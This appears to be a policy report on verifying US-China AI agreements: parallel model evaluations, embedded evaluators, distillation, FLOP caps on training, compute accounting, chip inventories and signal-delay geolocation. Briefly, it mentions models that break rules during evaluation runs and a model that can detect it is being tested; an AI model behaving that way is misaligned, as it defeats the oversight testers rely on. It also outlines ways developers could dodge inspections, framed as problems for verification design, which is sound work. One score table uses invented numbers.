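| Common definitions | Names of risks, levels of severity | Almost nothing | None for public texts | Both adopt a term and apply it to different things |
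| Same public tests, run separately | Choice of tests, model versions, settings | A little about testing skill | Few | Each side publishes only its rival's bad scores |
| Comparing methods on one open model | Prompts, tools, time limits, scoring rules | Ways to draw out dangerous abilities | US export licences for unpublished software sent to listed organisations | Scores differ and neither side will show its logs |
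| Exchanging results of secret tests | Scores and margins of error | Which weaknesses worry each government | Secrecy laws; Chinese limits on reporting software flaws abroad | Results arrive only after they are public |
| Access before release | A controlled connection to a new model | Capabilities, launch plans, outputs a rival could train on | Export rules on both sides, including China's draft licence | Testers get a few days or a weaker version |
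| Evaluators inside a company | Logs, staff, internal models | Training methods, possibly weights | US rules on showing technology to foreigners; Chinese secrecy and counter-espionage law | Evaluators lose access or cannot report what they find |

The definitions need more work than their place in the table suggests. In July 2026, China's industry ministry began building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). CAISI's and UK AISI's recent tests of Chinese models have mostly been about hacking. Officials could agree to exchange "safety results" and then find that the two sides had been measuring different things.

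The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would probably reach the third step at most. That step is also the first to involve real secrets, because a skilled tester's prompts can make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. The two sides could leave those prompts out and compare only ordinary settings, such as how many attempts a model gets. They would learn less but still find out whether their basic scores agreed.

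Within each camp, developers already let outsiders test models before release. The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it came out in 2024. Zhipu worked with two Chinese universities and several security firms on GLM-5.3, and had counted 2,436 confirmed software flaws by launch. It also delayed the release by two weeks for more safety tests. So Zhipu knows how to give outsiders early access, but letting in foreign testers would be new.

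### Evaluators with a desk in the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They can talk to engineers, read logs and watch how the company uses its unreleased models. This covers most of what a test of published weights misses. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them in his September essay, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

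The value of the pledges depends on details such as who picks the evaluators, who pays them, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. An evaluator who can report problems only to management is closer to an internal auditor. A foreign government would want to know that someone outside the company hears about serious problems.

By early December 2026, no Chinese company was publicly known to have made a similar pledge, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was known to have offered a place to a Chinese evaluator. Amodei's plan makes such an offer unlikely, because it deals with authoritarian governments only in the last of its three steps. American export rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States.

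A more realistic arrangement would use domestic evaluators on both sides. Zhipu could admit staff from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Anthropic could admit an American testing organisation, and the two teams could agree on what to look for and how to report it. But Washington would doubt the independence of a state-backed laboratory, and Beijing might doubt an American group whose staff used to work for Anthropic. An observer from a third country on each team would help, but each company would then worry about admitting a foreigner.

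### A parallel test of GLM-5.3

Suppose that CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory want to know whether they would agree about how dangerous a model is for cyberattacks. GLM-5.3 suits the purpose because both can download it and others have published results to compare with. They could proceed like this:

1. Each side downloads the weights and computes a digital fingerprint of the files. If the fingerprints match, they have the same model. (Whether customers are using that same model is a separate problem.)
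2. They agree on the settings, including the software that runs the model, the tools it may use, the number of attempts and the amount of text it may produce.
3. Both run ExploitBench, ten attempts at each of the 41 tasks. The tasks are public, so they can compare everything.
4. Each side writes 100 new hacking tasks and keeps them secret. It sends the other a fingerprint of the task file, so that it can't quietly change the tasks after seeing the results.
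5. Each runs its secret tasks on GLM-5.3 and on the older GLM-5.2.
6. They exchange a short score sheet and nothing else.

With invented numbers, the sheet might look like this:

| Agreed score | CAISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Public test: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | 61 |
| Secret test: GLM-5.2 solved | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Secret test: GLM-5.3 solved | 40 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
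| Improvement in odds between the models | 2.7 times | 2.5 times |
| GLM-5.3's successes that broke the rules | 6 | 9 |

The public test shows whether the two set-ups are equivalent. With a success rate of around 12%, two honestly reported totals would rarely differ by more than about 18 by chance, so a difference of 11 is no cause for concern. If the difference were 30, the engineers would return to the second step, because one side would probably have given the model better tools or more time.

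The raw scores on the secret tests differ because the Chinese tasks are easier, but the two sides can make them comparable by measuring the new model against an older one on each set. On the American tasks, the older model's odds of success are 20 to 80 and the new model's are 40 to 60, or 2.7 times as high. On the Chinese tasks, the new model's odds are 2.5 times as high as the older model's. Because these ratios are close, the two sides can agree on how much more capable the new model is without seeing each other's questions. More reference models would make the comparison more reliable, and CAISI's exam method can combine them.

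The last row is there because of Irregular's experience with memorised code. New tasks reduce that problem, but the testers should still read a sample of successful runs and count the ones where the model disobeyed instructions.

Either laboratory could lie; Shanghai, for instance, might report a low score to protect a Chinese company. If the model is open, CAISI has the same weights and would notice that its own tests showed a much bigger improvement. This check does not work for private models, so the two sides should practise on open ones first. If they later want to test a private model with secret questions, they will need a computer that neither controls alone. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, CAISI already has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for studying data without handing it over.

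The sheet should stay short, because a breakdown by type of attack, though more informative, would show each government where the other thought the model was strong. If a run turns up a real flaw in a piece of software, the tester should tell its maker, which Chinese law allows.

### Whether a test teaches the rival what to build

A good test of a dangerous skill can also be used to teach a model that skill. Reinforcement learning trains models on graded tasks, so a hacking task with an automatic grader is close to a ready-made training exercise. Giving a rival 100 such tasks would save its engineers a lot of work. In biology, the questions themselves might reveal which steps in making a pathogen are hardest, which matters to terrorists as well as governments.

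This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but a much weaker reason not to exchange scores. Zhipu already trains and tests its models on cyber tasks, and it published its ExploitBench result without Washington's help. It would learn little about how to reach 50 from a score of 40 out of 100 on questions it has never seen. The case for withholding methods of drawing out a model's abilities is somewhere between the two, because these methods help a tester find the danger but also help a developer or a hacker get more out of the model. The two governments could reasonably leave them out of the exchange permanently.

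The objection also holds only if testing exposes more than it protects. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data while making a recent model, but the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark. A company that takes such a precaution would want to know that it had hardly worked. Other countries would too, since anyone could soon run the model.

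### The quarrel over distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, is the bigger obstacle to giving Chinese testers access to American models. It is much cheaper than developing the same skills independently. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. In November, the House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress relied on abilities taken from American models, but added that American firms were helping to supply the training data.

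Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's improvement and credits changes to the model's design. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model did so much worse than American ones at building exploits. A distilled model might well handle common tasks and fail at the hardest ones, but so might a model whose developer had fewer chips or trained it too narrowly for well-known tests. Outsiders therefore can't settle the question with a benchmark. The American companies have better evidence in their account records, most of which they have not published.

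The dispute affects testing because a tester, like a company distilling a model, sends the model many questions and keeps the answers. UK AISI allows five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, for a total of up to 875 million. Ten runs on the simulated network could add another billion. Most of those tokens come from the model rereading its own earlier work, but the rest would still be a useful record of how a leading model plans an attack. An American company would be right to refuse to send such records to a laboratory in Shanghai.

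The company could still let the laboratory test the model by running the laboratory's questions on a server the company controls, returning only the scores and deleting the rest. The laboratory would then have to trust the company not to read the questions. A contract could also forbid the laboratory from training on anything it sees, but a California court would have trouble enforcing that in China. The first exchanges should therefore use models that anyone can download.

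Washington will probably keep treating distillation as a matter of how far ahead America is. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that several people there said stricter chip controls and measures against distillation would give the United States a big enough lead to slow down comfortably, but none of them could say how big that lead had to be. With better tests, they could estimate the lead in months more accurately, but they would still have to decide how many months were enough.

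## Writing a limit on training that can be checked

If two governments promised only to "slow down frontier AI", an inspector with access to every data centre in both countries could not tell whether they had kept the promise, because it does not specify how fast is too fast. Negotiators first have to turn the aim into a claim that is either true or false and that an inspector could collect evidence about.

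### From an aim to a claim

The right limit depends on what the governments fear. If they fear models that nobody can control, the natural limit would be on capabilities, but testers can only measure those after training, when someone may already have copied the weights. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that limits training FLOP instead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. They would rather limit capabilities, but say nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

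If the governments mainly fear being surprised, they may not need a cap. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which each country declares any training run above a certain size in advance and lets the other monitor it. This would be easier to accept than a cap because both countries could keep developing AI, but it wouldn't slow either of them down. A country that expected a decisive lead would have little reason to declare its runs in advance.

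If the concern is AI systems that build their successors, the size of a training run may be the wrong thing to measure. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes thresholds for automated AI research instead. When a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. These thresholds are closer to what worried the signatories of the July letter. But inspectors would have to know what a company's models were working on, while they can estimate FLOP from the number of chips and how long they ran.

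Suppose that the two governments choose a cap. A version that inspectors could check might read:

> No organisation in either country will use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. The total includes pre-training, all later training of the same weights, and any attempts the model generates for reinforcement learning. It covers chips that the organisation owns or rents anywhere in the world.

Lawyers on both sides have already worked with the 10²⁶ threshold. California's SB 53 uses it to define a frontier model, and so do the export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026. Most of the rest of the limit's wording is meant to close loopholes.

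### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

In a paper published through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues discuss how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that others can check. They describe three complementary approaches to verifying these claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by their names, the first relies on people with a right of access, the second on mathematics, and the third on equipment in and around the data centre. Each has some basis in existing practice or research.

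Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind an AI service offered to the public, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But they have no equivalent of the independent evaluator Amodei proposes, who would stay inside a lab while it develops a model. People can notice things that no instrument was designed to measure, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection among its verification mechanisms. Without tools, however, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

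Proof addresses that problem for computations that the developer has declared. The developer runs an agreed program on its private data and hands over the result in a form that lets the other side confirm that it used the right program and data. Lawfare describes this as a way to verify a treaty without giving up secrets. Dong, at Tsinghua University, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, which suggests that the idea has support in both countries. But a proof about one computation can't be used to detect another that the developer didn't declare.

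*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides trust to carry out sensitive checks. It concludes that rules about data-centre computations cannot be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, which makes the second conclusion more persuasive. The effort so far is still small, however. Amodo, for instance, is building its pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips.

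The cap above would need all three: equipment to record what the declared chips did, proofs or repeated calculations to check whether the records were true, and people to look for undeclared chips and projects.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The size of a training run is roughly:

**FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens**

To process a token (a fragment of a word), the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six per parameter for each token.

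This formula is for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The run therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give an answer 18 times too high, so an agreement should say which parameters count.

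The time a run takes is:

**Time = FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)**

An H100 can do up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on 16-bit numbers. The chips often wait for data or for one another, so a good run reaches about 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip. At this rate, 100,000 chips finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, while 760 chips need about 10 years.

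Inspectors can use the two formulas together to test a declaration. The 2.66 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3's pre-training imply a plausible 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip. If DeepSeek had claimed ten million chip-hours for the same model, its chips would have been running at less than a tenth of their peak speed, and an inspector should ask what else they had been used for.

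A developer might also try to lower its total by using a different number format, since chips work faster on shorter numbers. The MIRI draft prevents this by counting operations both as performed and as 16-bit equivalents, and using the higher total.

### What would settle each claim

Instead of capping FLOP, or in addition to it, negotiators could choose one of Amodo's three example claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What it would not rule out |
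|---|---|---|
| No training run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP | A complete list of chips, records of what each one did, and checks on a sample of the records | Nothing, if the list really is complete |
| These chips do only inference | Slow outside connections, and checks that the chips keep running the same weights | Training a different model on the answers |
| This model passed the agreed tests | Test logs, and matching digital fingerprints of the tested model and the one in use | Dangerous abilities that the tests missed |
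| Training follows the declared code and data | Code and data lodged in advance, copies of the weights saved during the run, and parts of the run repeated on trusted chips | A second run somewhere else |

The FLOP cap is the hardest to verify because it requires showing that a country has not carried out a prohibited training run anywhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a record of what its chips do, inspectors verify it, and the operator then shows that the chip-hours left over are too few for a violation. For example, 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ useful FLOP in a year. If inspectors can account for 97% of that, the other 3% could produce at most 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, too little for a prohibited run that year. The unexplained chip-hours would have to be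 carried over from year to year, though, because in less than three years they would add up to enough for a prohibited run.

A claim about inference covers fewer chips and is easier to check. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange gradients, the corrections to its weights, while a model that answers questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips, but only a slow connection to the outside. Such a group could still train a model by itself, but would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

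The attempts at tasks that a model generates for reinforcement learning are also text, so they would pass easily through the slow connection. The chips would be doing only inference, but they would be helping to train a new model somewhere else. Checking that the weights never change would stop the developer from sending in the updated versions of the model that this training periodically needs.

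For the claim about tests, the problem is proving that the company's customers or engineers are using the same model that the testers saw. Scher and Thiergart suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. Even perfect security would not make up for a poor test, or for a model that can detect that it is being tested.

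Checking the claim about code and data requires the most access. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could read the code and data at the developer's site but could not take away any storage devices. They would still see what the developer most wants to keep from competitors, so this claim is better suited to a few large runs than to everything the developer does.

The best combination is probably to restrict most of a country's chips to inference and reserve the detailed checks for the few sites that train large models. Inspectors would then have fewer chip-hours to account for in other ways.

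### How many records to check

Inspectors can't examine every record, but a random sample is often enough. If a fraction f of the records is false and they check n of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is:

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that a random sample of n records contains no false ones is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one false record, n has to be roughly 3 divided by f.

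| Share of false records | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of records inspectors must check depends on the share that belongs to a secret run, and hardly at all on the total. A fleet of 100,000 H100s produces 876 million chip-hours a year, and a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 8% of them. If inspectors checked 37 of the year's chip-hours at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one from the run. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need about 3,800 checks to have the same chance.

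The formula only works if the operator has to hand in its records before it learns which ones the inspectors will pick. Each check must also be able to detect a false record, usually by rerunning the declared work. If the check misses half of the false records, inspectors need about twice as many checks. Sampling records can't reveal a chip that has no records, so inspectors need a separate way to find undeclared chips.

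### Why a FLOP limit weakens over time

Even if every record is true, a fixed limit will gradually stop working as the negotiators intended. Scher and colleagues cite 2024 research which found that better training methods cut the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach when the agreement is signed would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 10²⁴ after a little over four years. Both countries could then obey the cap and still train models it was meant to prevent.

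Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The average rate of progress may be higher now that models do some of the AI research.

Cutting the limit to a third every year would keep up with the measured rate of improvement in training methods, but inspectors would need about three times as many checks each year and would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. They would rather stop the improvement by banning research into better training methods and allowing only approved techniques in monitored runs.

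They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it necessary here. They also think compliance can be checked through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That seems optimistic, since a researcher can have a new idea without using any chips. An annual review that lowers the limit unless both sides agree otherwise would be easier to negotiate, but the agreement might then last only a few years.

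Reinforcement learning also weakens a limit. Generating each token of an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on that token takes about 6. If the developer trains on only one attempt in ten, generating the attempts takes more than three-quarters of the compute. A rule that counted only the adjustments to the weights would miss that compute, so the sample clause includes the attempts. It also adds up all training of the same weights, because a developer could otherwise stop just short of 10²⁶ FLOP, declare the model finished and begin a "new" run with it.

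The sample clause does not cover distillation, because the FLOP used to train the original model don't count toward the total for the model that copies it. To count them, inspectors would have to trace where the training data came from.

Daley points out that developers can also give a finished model new abilities by letting it reason for longer, without any new training run. The gain varies by task, so negotiators have no simple rate for adjusting the limit, like the threefold one for algorithms. One possible remedy is to also limit the number of chips a company may use to run unreleased models internally. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights in one secure, closely monitored data centre. Both measures would be more intrusive than a limit on training, because inspectors would have to watch models that a company uses every day.

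Finally, a developer could divide a run among many sites. A data centre with 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but twenty of them together would need 29 days, or 36 if they lost a fifth of their speed to slow connections. Harack and colleagues assume that such losses will be small and conclude that even small data centres need checking. The limit must therefore apply to the whole run, wherever the chips are. The MIRI draft counts chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or are networked to work on the same job.

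Better monitoring would help with divided runs and uncounted attempts, but not with more efficient algorithms, which would make the numerical limit out of date even if inspectors did their job properly.

### The much lower limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues allow for some of this by setting their limits far below 10²⁶.

| FLOP | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
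|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | No training run allowed | 5 years | 960 |
| Above 10²³ | No post-training allowed | 6 months | 96 |
| 10²² to the relevant limit | Allowed only with advance approval and monitoring | 18 days | 10 |
| Below 10²² | No oversight | Less than 18 days | Fewer than 10 |

The times in the table are for 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft allows outside declared facilities. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues say it would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP if the chips always ran at peak speed. The table uses a more realistic rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip.

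The top limit would prohibit training DeepSeek V3, a model from 2024, again. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it this low to leave some room for algorithms to improve before models trained within the limit become dangerous. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the limit. Many of them have published weights that nobody can take back, so the draft separately limits how much anyone can train them further.

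A developer planning a run between the thresholds would have to submit all its code and data and an estimate of the FLOP it would use. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

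Lowering the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would offset a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the measured rate, but it would require about a hundred times as many checks. On a fleet of 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of all chip-hours. The groups of 128 chips that could safely do inference under the higher limit would also become a problem, because one group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than eight months. Negotiators should therefore work out how well they can check compliance before they choose a limit.

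### How much certainty is enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites, but each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides also disagreed about other matters and never reached a complete ban. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

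The sampling formula shows why science could not settle the argument. Suppose a tenth of the year's unexplained tremors were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 27% chance of finding a test, and seven would have a 52% chance. Real inspectors would do better because they would pick the most suspicious tremors. But no formula could determine whether a one-in-two chance of exposure would deter Moscow, or whether Washington could tolerate the tests it missed. Daley calls each number a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

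Opponents of the ban also used the uncertainty. A bomb exploded in a large underground cavity produces a weaker signal, and they assumed that this would be easy to arrange. An opponent of an AI agreement could likewise assume that a developer could easily hide a training run by dividing it among hundreds of small sites. This is possible, but the developer would still have to get the chips, connect them and keep everyone involved quiet.

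In 1974 the two countries settled for a limit on size instead, agreeing not to conduct underground tests larger than 150 kilotons. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after they negotiated new verification measures.

Negotiators can reduce this kind of dispute by agreeing in advance on the smallest secret run that inspectors must be able to catch, how likely they must be to catch it, and how soon. Suppose a country has a million H100s and secretly uses 100,000 of them for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about a month. The run occupies a tenth of the chips, so 29 random checks during that month have a 95% chance of finding it. If the same 29 checks are spread over a year, the chance falls to about 21%, and even a successful check might come months after the developer had copied the weights.

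The required probability of detecting a training run depends on the original aim. If the aim is to avoid surprises, a government might accept a one-in-ten chance of missing a run, particularly if its intelligence agencies would probably learn of it anyway. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so they would consider even a one-in-twenty chance far too high.

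The two governments could test what verification can achieve before they agree on any limit. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the new bilateral dialogue to prepare verification measures. Scientists did something similar for nuclear tests, but Daley notes that they needed two decades to develop and test ideas that later went into the comprehensive test-ban treaty. For AI, he wants short rounds of testing that measure both what each method detects and what sensitive information it reveals. American officials would have reason to care about what the methods reveal, because Chinese inspectors would expect to make as many checks in the United States as American inspectors make in China.

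## Counting AI chips and searching for undeclared ones

Inspectors can only check a limit on training if they know how many chips a country has and where they are, and nobody currently knows this even for the world as a whole. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, and it could name the companies that own 15.7 million of the chips, so a determined effort by governments would find more. But governments would have to find nearly all of them, because 1% of the total is about 200,000 chips, which could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks if they were as fast as H100s.

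### From the factory to the scrapyard

An inventory would start with the companies that make the chips, because so few companies do. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and also dominates packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory at the required quality, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

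Different companies make the processors and the memory, so inspectors can check one company's records against another's. An H100 has five working stacks of memory. Suppose the memory makers sold five million stacks for H100s, but TSMC reported packaging only 900,000 chips. That would leave half a million stacks unexplained, enough for 100,000 more chips. Some stacks always end up in faulty units, but the packaging plant should be able to show inspectors those units.

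Each finished chip gets an entry in a registry, with its serial number, model, owner and location. Governments separately declare their data centres and the number of chips in each. If the makers shipped 120,000 chips to a company but only 100,000 are declared, inspectors can ask about the other 20,000 before visiting any data centre.

The next step is a physical count, which Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin with existing technology if governments let them in. Inspectors could read serial numbers quickly through a server's own software, but the operator controls that software, so they would also have to open some servers and look. They should count the chips at all of a country's sites within the same few days, so that the operator can't move chips already counted at one site to another to be counted again.

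After the count, inspectors can keep it valid by sealing crates of spare chips and putting cameras at the exits so that nothing leaves unnoticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests using cameras to protect the inspectors' own equipment, and checking that builders have not left hidden rooms for an undeclared cluster, since a camera at the door can't show what was in such a room before the door was fitted.

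Chips also change hands and wear out. A seller should have to register a sale before shipping the chips and remain responsible for them until the buyer confirms delivery. The United States has done something like this for weapons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, whose officials check buyers before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

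Scrapping is easier to overlook. If an operator with 100,000 chips falsely reported that 5% had failed in a year, it could divert 5,000 working chips to a secret site without creating a discrepancy in its records. Operators would therefore have to keep failed chips until an inspector had matched their serial numbers and watched someone destroy them.

### A count of 100,000 chips

Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and 100 of them (0.1%) are missing. By the sampling formula for false records, inspectors who check about 3,000 of the declared chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, and would find three missing on average.

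If the inspectors find three gaps, the best estimate is that 100 chips are missing, but the true number could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 290, so they would have to go on to a fuller count. They should also draw individual serial numbers at random rather than servers, because someone who steals chips may well take whole servers. Chips often come eight to a server, so about 12 of the 12,500 servers would then be missing. Choosing 375 servers and checking all 3,000 chips inside would be more convenient, but the sample would have only about a 30% chance of including a missing server. Drawing 3,000 serial numbers would send the inspectors to roughly 2,700 different servers. At five minutes per chip, the job takes 250 hours, or about three working days for a team of ten.

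Whether 100 missing chips matter depends on the limit on training compute. They would take about 80 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so under that cap their absence should not end an agreement. The MIRI treaty draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit the same chips could exceed in less than ten months.

A much larger weakness of the method is that it cannot detect undeclared chips, because inspectors draw their sample from the operator's declaration. If the company has another 20,000 chips in a warehouse across town, all 3,000 checks will still come out clean, as would 30,000 checks or a full count of the declared site. Inspectors can find the warehouse only by comparing the declaration with someone else's records or by looking for the building.

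### Old chips, smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Factory records work best for chips that haven't been made yet. No treaty registry recorded the chips already in use when they left the factory, and many have since passed through resellers. Most also lack secure hardware that could report their location. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing a secure add-on processor for existing servers would take one to three years, and that developing new chips with stronger security and replacing most of the old stock would take two to five.

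Smuggled chips come with false paperwork. The most prominent suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers and has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk. That would buy roughly 240,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, the 2025 price used in the MIRI draft, though newer models cost more. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted some of its chips to China, but have not publicly established how many, if any.

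The Megaspeed case also suggests that tracing chips through records can take many times longer than an illegal training run. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, and American agents visited it with the Singapore police. In November 2026 the criminal investigation was still open, and Singapore and Malaysia were looking into whether servers had been sent somewhere other than their declared destination.

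China's own production is even harder to count. American and Taiwanese companies have no records of the chips that Chinese factories make for Huawei, so an American inspector would need access to the factories. Some Chinese-designed chips came from abroad. ChinaTalk describes a loophole that let foundries and packaging firms certify for themselves that advanced chips for Chinese designers needed no licence. The United States closed it in November 2026, but it is not yet clear how many chips went through.

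Chips that China buys legally are the easiest to count, because each one has an exporter who knows where it went, at least at first. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps licensed shipments of a given chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen their own remote users.

Only estimates exist for the rest, and most are rough. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tried to estimate the scale of smuggling, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of American export controls, gave Congress a figure for Huawei. ChinaTalk published a model of China's total compute in November 2026.

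| What | Estimate | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips attributed to China | 1.12 million chips | Epoch AI, as cited by Koopmanschap and Barten |
| All compute available to Chinese companies, including rentals abroad | About 6 million H100-equivalents | Implied by ChinaTalk's model |
| The part of it suitable for training the most advanced models | About 3.6 million H100-equivalents | Implied by the same model |
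| Compute rented abroad | About 1.2 million H100-equivalents | The same model |
| Chips smuggled into China in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000 | Center for a New American Security |
| AI chips Huawei could make in 2025 | At most 200,000 | Kessler |

The figures for smuggling and for Huawei are now old. Kessler's figure was also an upper limit, given by the official responsible for keeping the number low, and some private analysts gave much higher figures. ChinaTalk rightly calls its own numbers "illustrative, not gospel". In April it estimated that rented compute made up more than a third of China's total. It has since lowered that estimate to a fifth, using a new model.

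Even without the rentals, ChinaTalk's total is more than four times Epoch's. Epoch counts chips, while ChinaTalk converts them into H100 equivalents, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than three million. So if China left 100,000 H100s out of a declaration, enough for a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, nobody could tell by comparing the declaration with the published estimates.

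Traces in a model can sometimes indicate which chips it was trained on. According to ChinaTalk, an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers were trained on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's successor to the H100 generation. Chinese companies can get these chips only by renting or smuggling them. Even if the analysis is right, it doesn't show how many chips the developers used or in which country.

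### Checking location by signal delay

Inspectors could check a chip's location without visiting it by timing a message. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so:

**Greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2**

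If the signed answer comes back within one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 km from the server. The real distance is usually shorter because slow equipment and winding cables add delay. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can make it seem closer only by using a radio link, which is faster than fibre and would raise the limit to 150 km.

This is precise enough for many purposes. A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor could answer a server just across the strait in Singapore in well under a millisecond. If someone moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the answer would take at least 17 milliseconds by radio or 26 by fibre. Using several servers in different places can narrow the position further. The method can't always show which side of a border a chip is on, since a 100 km radius around a server in Hong Kong includes all of Shenzhen.

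The weak point is the key, because today's chips can't stop a well-equipped attacker from extracting it, as MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report explains. The attacker could then put the key in a cheap computer near the server, and that computer would keep answering on time while the chip worked somewhere else. A chip can also be switched off or disconnected from the network. If a chip stopped answering, the rules would have to treat that as a reason for a visit, even though the cause would sometimes be a fault such as a broken cable.

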